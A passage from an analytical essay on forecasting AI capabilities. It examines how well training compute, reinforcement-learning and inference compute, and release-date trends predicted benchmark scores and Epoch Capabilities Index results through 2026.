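One possible explanation is that reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer, as it can in mathematics. This fits the pattern only loosely, because reasoning models also did better on AidanBench, which tests open-ended creative answers. On that benchmark, o1 beat GPT-4.5, a non-reasoning model that probably had more training compute. Even someone who knew in 2024 that reasoning models were coming could not have predicted exactly which curves would move, or how far.

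The uneven gains also weaken predictions of average scores, which had been the most reliable kind. After September 2024, an old curve's error on an average depends on how many of the benchmarks in it have answers a computer can check. Many do, because such benchmarks are easier to mark.

### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

The clearest case where ranking models by training compute failed was GPT-5, released in August 2025. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that GPT-5 very likely took less training compute than its immediate predecessor, GPT-4.5, yet it outperformed GPT-4.5 on many tasks, including coding and search. Earlier generations had each used about 100 times as much training compute as the one before.

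A sigmoid that rises with compute always predicts a lower score for the model with less compute. Changing its slope, floor or ceiling cannot reverse that order, so refitting the curve with both models in the data would not remove the error.

Epoch AI explains the reversal with a rough cost comparison. Before reasoning models, a developer might spend $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training. With the new methods, the same $2 million of post-training could give equal performance after only $20 million of pre-training. OpenAI could have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have taken more experiments, training material and time. Meanwhile, competitors were pressing it to release something soon.

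The evidence for the reversal is indirect because OpenAI hasn't disclosed either model's compute, but the wider pattern is consistent with it. Epoch AI estimates that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times its training compute. GPT-4 scored 33% on GPQA Diamond. Three times the compute should add less than 6 points, but o1 had scored 77% by September 2024.

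### Counting reinforcement-learning compute

The usual compute estimate, 6ND, covers only pre-training. Adding the compute spent on reinforcement learning changes almost nothing for the early reasoning models. In Epoch AI's cost comparison, the totals for equal performance are $202 million and $22 million, so a curve based on total compute would still be wrong by a factor of nine.

The omission becomes more serious as developers use more compute for reinforcement learning. Epoch AI cites an estimate that they could increase this compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, reinforcement learning compute that started at 1% of pre-training compute would match it in eight months, after which such fast growth would soon become unaffordable. In the meantime, a FLOP of reinforcement learning and a FLOP of pre-training have very different effects on the score, so a predictor needs a separate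 term for each.

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, worked out such a predictor using chess, where they could afford to vary both kinds of training. They trained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on records of human games, then on examples of reasoning written as chess moves, and finally by reinforcement learning on puzzles with known solutions. Their formula for the share of puzzles solved at the first attempt is

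R = f(L) + g(N, T) × (log₁₀ C_RL − log₁₀ C_ref)

L is the model's loss after pre-training, N its number of parameters, T its number of pre-training tokens, and C_RL the compute for reinforcement learning. C_ref is a fixed reference level of 10²⁰ FLOP. The first term is the score at that level, and g is the gain from each tenfold increase in C_RL. Models with lower pre-training loss scored higher at the reference level, with a rank correlation of 0.99. The gain g rose mainly with the number of pre-training tokens.

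Shen and colleagues checked the formula by leaving out one training run at a time and predicting it from the others. The predictions were good when they supplied the missing run's actual pre-training loss, but most of the runs left out lie between others of the same kind, so the check involves little extrapolation. The formula failed on easy puzzles, where strong models were close to the maximum score and a straight line no longer fitted. In a smaller experiment with a 1-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematical text, Shen and colleagues found the same relations between pre-training and later gains.

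Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, did test an extrapolation. They trained Qwen3-14B by reinforcement learning on 48,000 mathematics problems, and trained a second copy on the same problems plus 5,000 programming tasks. They fitted two curves to the scores from the first 200 training steps. One was a straight line in log compute and the other a sigmoid,

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

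where R₀ is the starting score, A the ceiling, C_mid the compute at which the model has made half the possible gain, and B the steepness. They then continued both runs to step 350, nearly twice the compute.

The straight line and the sigmoid both fitted the first 200 steps almost perfectly, with an average R² above 0.99, and often looked the same, so a forecaster at step 200 could not have told which to use. After the curves separated, the model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while the one whose training included programming tasks levelled off and followed the sigmoid better. Predictions for mathematics were reliable with either training mixture, but those for programming and planning were much less so.

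Twice the compute is only 0.3 orders of magnitude, and the predictions were for the same two runs, not new models. Cheng and colleagues also found that the effects outside mathematics depend on the starting model. Qwen and Google's Gemma were trained on the same problems, but their scores on many other tasks moved in opposite directions. So even a correct figure for reinforcement-learning compute would not be enough to predict many scores.

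### Inference compute as a second axis

Inference compute is the computation a model uses while answering, and the number of tokens it reads and writes serves as a rough measure. The simplest way to include it is to add a second term to the sigmoid:

ln(y/(1 − y)) = a + b log C + c log I

Here C is training compute and I is inference compute. A model with a tenth of the training compute could reach the same score by using b/c orders of magnitude more inference compute. In this formula, more inference compute always raises the score, so a small model could in principle match any large one.

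*Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) finds that accuracy at first rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of inference compute, then levels off at a point that depends on the task. Accuracy leveled off below 10¹⁶ FLOP on GSM8K and MATH-500, but only with considerably more compute on GPQA and AIME 2025.

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute measured how much the token budget matters for leading models. They gave six models from OpenAI and Anthropic much larger budgets than usual and let them submit answers repeatedly. The last column below shows the average gain per tenfold increase in budget.

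| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget | Average gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (research-level mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
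| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Using ten times as many tokens raised FrontierMath scores by about as many points as ten times the training compute raises GPQA Diamond scores, but it barely raised HealthBench scores. A two-axis predictor would therefore need a different c for each benchmark. It would probably also need a different c for each generation of models, because the two oldest models stopped improving on FrontierMath at smaller token budgets than most of the newer ones.

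The exact sizes are less certain. The FrontierMath sample contained only 12 problems, so each was worth about 8 points. McFadyen and colleagues also counted a problem as solved if any submission was correct, even when the model had no way of knowing which one was. This is more generous than an ordinary benchmark, which counts only one answer per problem.

McFadyen and colleagues did not relate their results to training compute, but Fernando Ruiloba Portilla did so during a fellowship with the technical governance team of MIRI, a research institute that has proposed international limits on training compute. In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (2026), he asked whether such limits would still restrict what models can do if developers could make up for less training by having models reason for longer. The analysis is his own and doesn't necessarily represent MIRI's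 view.

Ruiloba Portilla sorted published results on four benchmarks by training compute and by the number of tokens used, then averaged the ten best scores in each group. At a given token budget, models with more training compute generally scored higher. Models trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP needed 111,300 tokens to reach 70% on GPQA Diamond, while those trained with about 10²⁴ needed 1.6 million. He puts the difference at 1.4 orders of magnitude, but these two token counts differ by a factor of 14, or about 1.2 orders of magnitude.

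This is the best evidence that training compute still helps to predict scores once thinking time is held fixed, but it has weaknesses. Groups with more models tend to have higher top-ten averages. Ruiloba Portilla also did not hold release date constant in this comparison, so some of the advantage of models with more compute could come from newer methods. He notes that most of the compute figures for closed models are estimates, with errors large enough to affect the trade-off, and that the data were too sparse to separate the effects of training compute, tokens and release date all at once.

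A cleaner comparison in the same analysis uses two open-weight reasoning models that OpenAI released on the same day, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. The larger model took about nine times as much compute to train and scored higher at every thinking setting. Which model gained more from extra thinking depended on the benchmark. The larger model gained about five times as much as the smaller one on SciCode, a test of scientific programming, but the smaller model gained more on tau2-bench, a test of customer-service tasks. The formula with two separate terms cannot describe this, because in that formula extra thinking raises the log-odds equally for both models.

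### A separate curve for reasoning models

A forecaster could also keep training compute as the only predictor and fit one curve to ordinary models and another to reasoning models. This accounts for the jump between the two groups, but some models are hard to classify. Claude 3.7 Sonnet can run as either type. DeepSeek-V3 is nominally an ordinary model, but Epoch AI notes that DeepSeek trained it partly on the outputs of an early version of R1.

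The curve for reasoning models would also go out of date quickly while developers were still scaling up reinforcement learning so fast. In the autumn of 2024, when forecasters most needed that curve, there were hardly any reasoning models to fit it to. Leaving reasoning models out, as Mertens and colleagues did, gives a slope with little bearing on the leading models of 2025 and 2026.

Zhang and colleagues point out that if a new kind of training recipe appeared, too many new models would score above their upper limit, which would signal that the limit needed refitting. A forecaster would notice the change after a few months of new releases, but would not have predicted it.

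No 2026 study appears to have fitted any of these repaired predictors to earlier models and tested it on later ones. Cheng and colleagues predicted how their own runs would continue, Shen and colleagues predicted runs within their own experiment, and Ruiloba Portilla described existing results. It is therefore unknown whether a predictor with terms for reinforcement learning and inference would predict new models' scores more accurately than the old curve.

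### The compute that developers don't disclose

Such a test would be easy to design but hard to carry out on the leading models, because their developers rarely publish the necessary figures. In Epoch AI's data for GPQA Diamond, none of the seven Claude models has a compute estimate. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro both scored 58%, more than any Llama model in the data, but neither could be used to estimate the slope. Zhang and colleagues' curve for leading models on this benchmark also includes only those with known compute. If the missing models are the most efficient, a curve fitted to the rest will predict scores that are too low.

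Estimates of training compute fill some of the gaps but introduce errors. Epoch AI's 90% interval for GPT-4 runs from 8.2 × 10²⁴ to 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. At 12 points per tenfold increase in compute, that range makes the predicted GPQA Diamond score uncertain by about 9 points. For GLM-4, a Chinese model, the estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, which is a range of 24 points. Epoch AI estimated Mistral Large's compute from a press report of its training cost.

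These errors make it hard to learn anything from a failed prediction. If a curve misses a new model's GPQA Diamond score by 10 points, the method may have failed, or the compute estimate may be wrong by a factor of seven. Guessing a model's undisclosed compute from how capable it seems would make the test circular, because the score would have helped determine the compute that is supposed to predict it. Epoch AI noted only that GPT-4o was more capable than GPT-4 and left its compute figure blank.

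Even if developers disclosed all their training compute, it would still be unclear how much of it to count for each model. Google trained Gemini 1.5 Flash partly on the outputs of the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro, and Epoch AI says that Flash's compute implicitly includes Pro's. Epoch AI raises the same question about any small model trained on text generated by a larger one. Counting the larger model's compute could increase the small model's total by a factor of ten or more, which would change the score that a curve predicts for it.

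## Did forecasts from release date hold up in 2026?

Because the training compute of most leading models is secret, Pimpale and colleagues based their published forecasts on release date. In February 2025 they predicted how well AI agents would do in January 2026 on software repair, hacking and machine-learning research. We can't measure how far those forecasts missed because we lack January 2026 scores from matching setups. We can, however, test the general approach on a broader index of model ability. Straight lines fitted to index scores by release date gave predictions for 2026 that were 6 to 21 points too low, depending on the cutoff date for the fit.

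### What Pimpale and colleagues predicted

The forecasts use release date to predict Elo, and Elo to predict benchmark scores, which was the second most accurate method in the backtest. Pimpale and colleagues made separate forecasts for a simple setup and for the best one. The simple setup used a scaffold, a program that lets a language model run commands and shows it the results. This scaffold offered two command shells and a file editor, and stopped after 50 messages or 2 million tokens. They ran 17 models with it on SWE-bench Verified and on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks. For the best setup, they added the top results from public leaderboards. For RE-Bench, they used scores for eight models from the research organisation METR, which had not put much effort into its setup.

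| Benchmark | January 2026, simple setup | January 2026, best setup | Target | Expected date (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 90% | March 2026 (October 2025 to September 2027), best setup |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 90% | December 2026 (April 2026 to April 2029), best setup |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | No forecast | 1.0 | December 2026 (August 2025 to May 2033), METR's setup |

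The same paper also gives the two SWE-bench forecasts as 55% and 85%, so a miss of a point or two would mean little.

The intervals are wide enough to include most outcomes. The one for SWE-bench Verified runs from October 2025 to September 2027, so it still has nine months left in December 2026. That forecast would be wrong only if agents reached 90% before the interval began or still fell short after it ended. The RE-Bench interval covers nearly eight years, so a correct forecast would be almost no evidence of whether the method works.

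### Where the 54% came from

Pimpale and colleagues published the ratings, dates and scores of the models they ran, and a rough refit to that table gives the same answer. Seven models set a new Elo record when they came out, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to o1. A line through them rises by 77 Elo points a year and reaches about 1,401 at the start of 2026. A least-squares sigmoid through all the models with a rating is approximately

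y = σ(0.013 × (R − 1,388))

where R is the Elo rating and y the share of SWE-bench problems solved. A rating of 1,401 gives 54%.

The refitted forecast also depends heavily on the models' release dates. The table lists GPT-3.5 Turbo under March 2022 and GPT-4 Turbo under November 2023, when the first versions of these models appeared or were announced. According to Epoch AI, the versions that Pimpale and colleagues ran came out in January and April 2024. GPT-3.5 Turbo was far behind the frontier by then. If it is left out and GPT-4 Turbo is dated to April 2024, the line climbs by 112 Elo points a year and the forecast for January 2026 becomes 68%. That steeper line rests on only ten months of data, so it isn't clearly better. But the two questionable dates change the forecast by 14 percentage points, which is more than this method's error of 9.5 points in the backtest.

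Elo ratings also predict a model's performance as an agent only loosely. With the same scaffold, GPT-4o (rated 1285) solved 21% of the SWE-bench problems and the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet (rated 1284) solved 33%. The forecast could therefore get the best model's rating right and still miss its SWE-bench score by more than 10 percentage points.

### What a fair comparison needs

The setup can matter as much as the model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33% with the simple scaffold and 62% with the best public scaffold known to use it. A developer's headline score from a carefully tuned agent should therefore be compared with the forecast of 87%, and a score from a plain, uniform scaffold with the forecast of 54%. Using the wrong forecast could make a perfect prediction look 33 points off.

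This distinction is less clear for reasoning models. Pimpale and colleagues say their scaffold uses no extra inference compute, but a reasoning model can think at length within a single message. Two of the 17 models, o1-mini and o1, already did so. A 2026 model run with the same scaffold may think for much longer than most of the models behind the forecast. A high score would then reflect that extra time as well as the expected progress.

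For the best setup, the scaffolds differed for almost every model. The fit also combined leaderboard results with scores from the simple scaffold, so it is hard to say exactly what the 87% represents. Pimpale and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of data for this forecast could be much better.

Cybench's small size also makes its forecasts hard to test. Its scores in the paper's table move in steps of 2.5 points, which implies 40 tasks. A score of 55% on 40 tasks has a standard error of about 8 points, so one result could hardly distinguish the forecast for the simple setup (55%) from the one for the best setup (66%). On SWE-bench Verified, which has about 500 problems, the standard error is about 2 points.

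Faulty problems could also make a sound forecast look too high. Pimpale and colleagues assumed that a perfect agent would score 100% on SWE-bench Verified and Cybench. Ho and colleagues warn that some benchmarks have high error rates, citing a review of SWE-bench Verified as part of their evidence. If 5% of the problems were impossible to pass as graded, an agent that solved 87% of the others would score about 83%. If more than 10% were impossible, no agent could reach the forecast score of 90% without cheating. Leaked solutions would have the opposite effect by raising scores.

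### One scale for many benchmarks

A single benchmark is a poor record of progress over several years, because models soon reach its maximum. Ho and colleagues, from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, joined 38 benchmarks into one scale. They assume that each model has a capability C and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α:

score = σ(α(C − D))

A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The slope sets how quickly scores rise around that point.

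The benchmarks can be joined because some models have scores on more than one of them. Suppose an easy and a hard benchmark both have a slope of 2, and the easy one has a difficulty of 0. Model A scores 50% on the easy benchmark, so its capability is 0. Model B scores 88% on the easy benchmark, so its capability is 1. It scores 12% on the hard benchmark, so that benchmark's difficulty is 2. Model C has a score only on the hard benchmark, where it gets 50%, so its capability is 2. A and C have no benchmark in common, but B's scores place them on the same scale.

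Ho and colleagues estimated all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by least squares. They used 1,324 scores from 179 models, which covered about a fifth of the possible pairs of model and benchmark. Adding the same amount to every capability and difficulty would not change the predicted scores, so they set WinoGrande's difficulty to zero. They also set its slope to 1 to fix the size of the unit.

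The capability scores are calculated without using compute or release date, so the trend over time is a finding, not an assumption. Among models that were the most capable when they came out, capability rose by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), which is about the gap between GPT-4.5 (2.09) and GPT-5 (2.65). Ho and colleagues extended the line to about 4.4 units in October 2028, a forecast they call naive because it ignores whatever drives the trend.

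They also tested a line fitted at the start of September 2024, just before reasoning models arrived. It slightly underestimated progress over the following year, when every model that pushed the frontier was a reasoning model. The trend may have steepened earlier, around April 2024, five months before OpenAI released o1-preview. Their search for a change of pace found an increase from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year at that point, but this is weak evidence because the search also found accelerations in 38% of artificial data sets that contained none.

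### The index in 2026

Epoch AI now applies the method to a growing collection of results to produce the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks, among them SWE-bench Verified and Cybench, and reports scores for 264 models. When a benchmark has a known error rate, Epoch AI rescales the scores so that the highest achievable score is 100%.

The forecast of 0.55 units a year can't be compared directly with scores on the newer ECI scale. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how the index's raw values become ECI points, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set to 130 and GPT-5 to 150, but gives no conversion from the units in the 2025 paper. The benchmarks and the fitting procedure have also changed. The ECI can still be used to test the forecast's assumption that the frontier keeps rising along a straight line.

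The table checks forecasts from release date using the scores that Epoch AI published in September 2026. The first three rows are simple refits to models that set a record at release, starting with GPT-4. The last row is Epoch AI's own trend for reasoning models.

| Models in the fit | Slope (points a year) | Date predicted | Predicted ECI | Actual frontier | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7, up to December 2024 | 8.4 | 1 January 2026 | 145 | 155 | −10 |
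| 7, up to December 2024 | 8.4 | 9 November 2026 | 153 | 174 | −21 |
| 12, up to October 2025 | 12.4 | 9 November 2026 | 164 | 174 | −10 |
| 13 reasoning models, up to June 2026 | 14 | 9 November 2026 | 168 | 174 | −6 |

The first row is the closest equivalent to the forecasts of Pimpale and colleagues, which used models up to o1 (December 2024). A forecaster with the same models and this index would have expected the frontier to reach 145 points by January 2026. OpenAI's o3 passed that level in April 2025, more than eight months early. The fit included o1-mini and o1, so the forecaster would have seen the first jump in scores from reasoning models, but two models were too few to show that the trend had become steeper.

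The third row uses data up to 17 November 2025, the same cutoff as the forecast by Ho and colleagues. Reasoning models had been setting records for more than a year by then, but the line was still 10 points too low a year later. It was only 4 points too low in June 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, so most of the error built up in the following five months.

The effect of a 10-point index error on a predicted score depends on the benchmark. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, with ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles. Both have a difficulty of about 145, but WeirdML's slope is 0.08 and ARC-AGI's is 0.21. An increase in the index from 145 to 155 raises the expected score from about 49% to 68% on WeirdML and from 48% to 88% on ARC-AGI. A forecaster who had every benchmark's curve exactly right could therefore still have missed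 January 2026 scores by about 20 or 40 percentage points because of error in the date line.

These refits use information that a real forecaster would have lacked, because Epoch AI calculated the older models' scores in 2026 with benchmarks and results that did not exist at the cutoff. Epoch AI notes that a model's score can change when other models are added to the data, even if nobody has retested it. The better information should generally have made the lines more accurate, but they were still too low.

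### How surprising was Claude Fable 5.2?

Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026, scored 174. Epoch AI's trend for reasoning models reaches that level around April 2027, five months later. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, say the model beat the trend but call its score "just one data point".

Claude Fable 5.2's score is at the edge of the trend's 90% prediction interval for that date, which ran from about 164 to 174. Whether it falls just inside or just outside depends on rounding and on a change Epoch AI made to its scoring method after fitting the trend. According to Bogaart and colleagues, the change moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by about 1 point on average.

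Individual models' scores can change more. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a score of 166, which had risen to 169 by November. A downward revision of the same size would halve Claude Fable 5.2's 6-point lead over the trend. But GPT-6.2 Astra joined Claude Fable 5.2 at the top of the index later in November, which makes it less likely that the lead is a fluke.

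Forecasts of ECI predict benchmark results, and a high ECI does not guarantee that a model can do a particular job. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

### Would compute have done better?

All these date lines were too conservative, as Pimpale and colleagues had warned their forecasts could be if models shifted to using more inference compute. Release date carries no information about the change in training, so the line adjusted only as new models were added to the fit. A forecaster who refitted it regularly would have had smaller errors, but only for forecasts over shorter periods.

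Pimpale and colleagues made no forecast from compute for the three agent benchmarks, and the ECI trends don't use compute either. We therefore can't compare the release-date line's 10-point error with a compute-based one, or conclude that compute would have predicted better.

One pair of models is evidence for forecasting from release date rather than training compute. GPT-5 scored 12 points higher on the ECI than GPT-4.5, although it very probably took less compute to train. A trend line based on release date would at least have predicted a rise. But a single pair is weak evidence about average errors.

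Ho and colleagues also estimated how much of the yearly gain came from better methods. Within three families of Llama models, each trained with one recipe, ten times the compute raised capability by about 0.39 units on average. After allowing for growth in compute, they attributed about 0.3 of the 0.55 units gained each year to better methods. A compute curve for a fixed recipe would miss that part of the gain. But their range for it is 0.1 to 0.5 units, or about a fifth to nine tenths of the total, which is too wide to tell how large such a curve's error would have been.

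A direct test would fit a line to scores by release date and a curve to scores by compute, using the same models released through the end of 2024, then compare their errors on the same later models. This would be possible for the open-weight models in the index that have published sizes and token counts.
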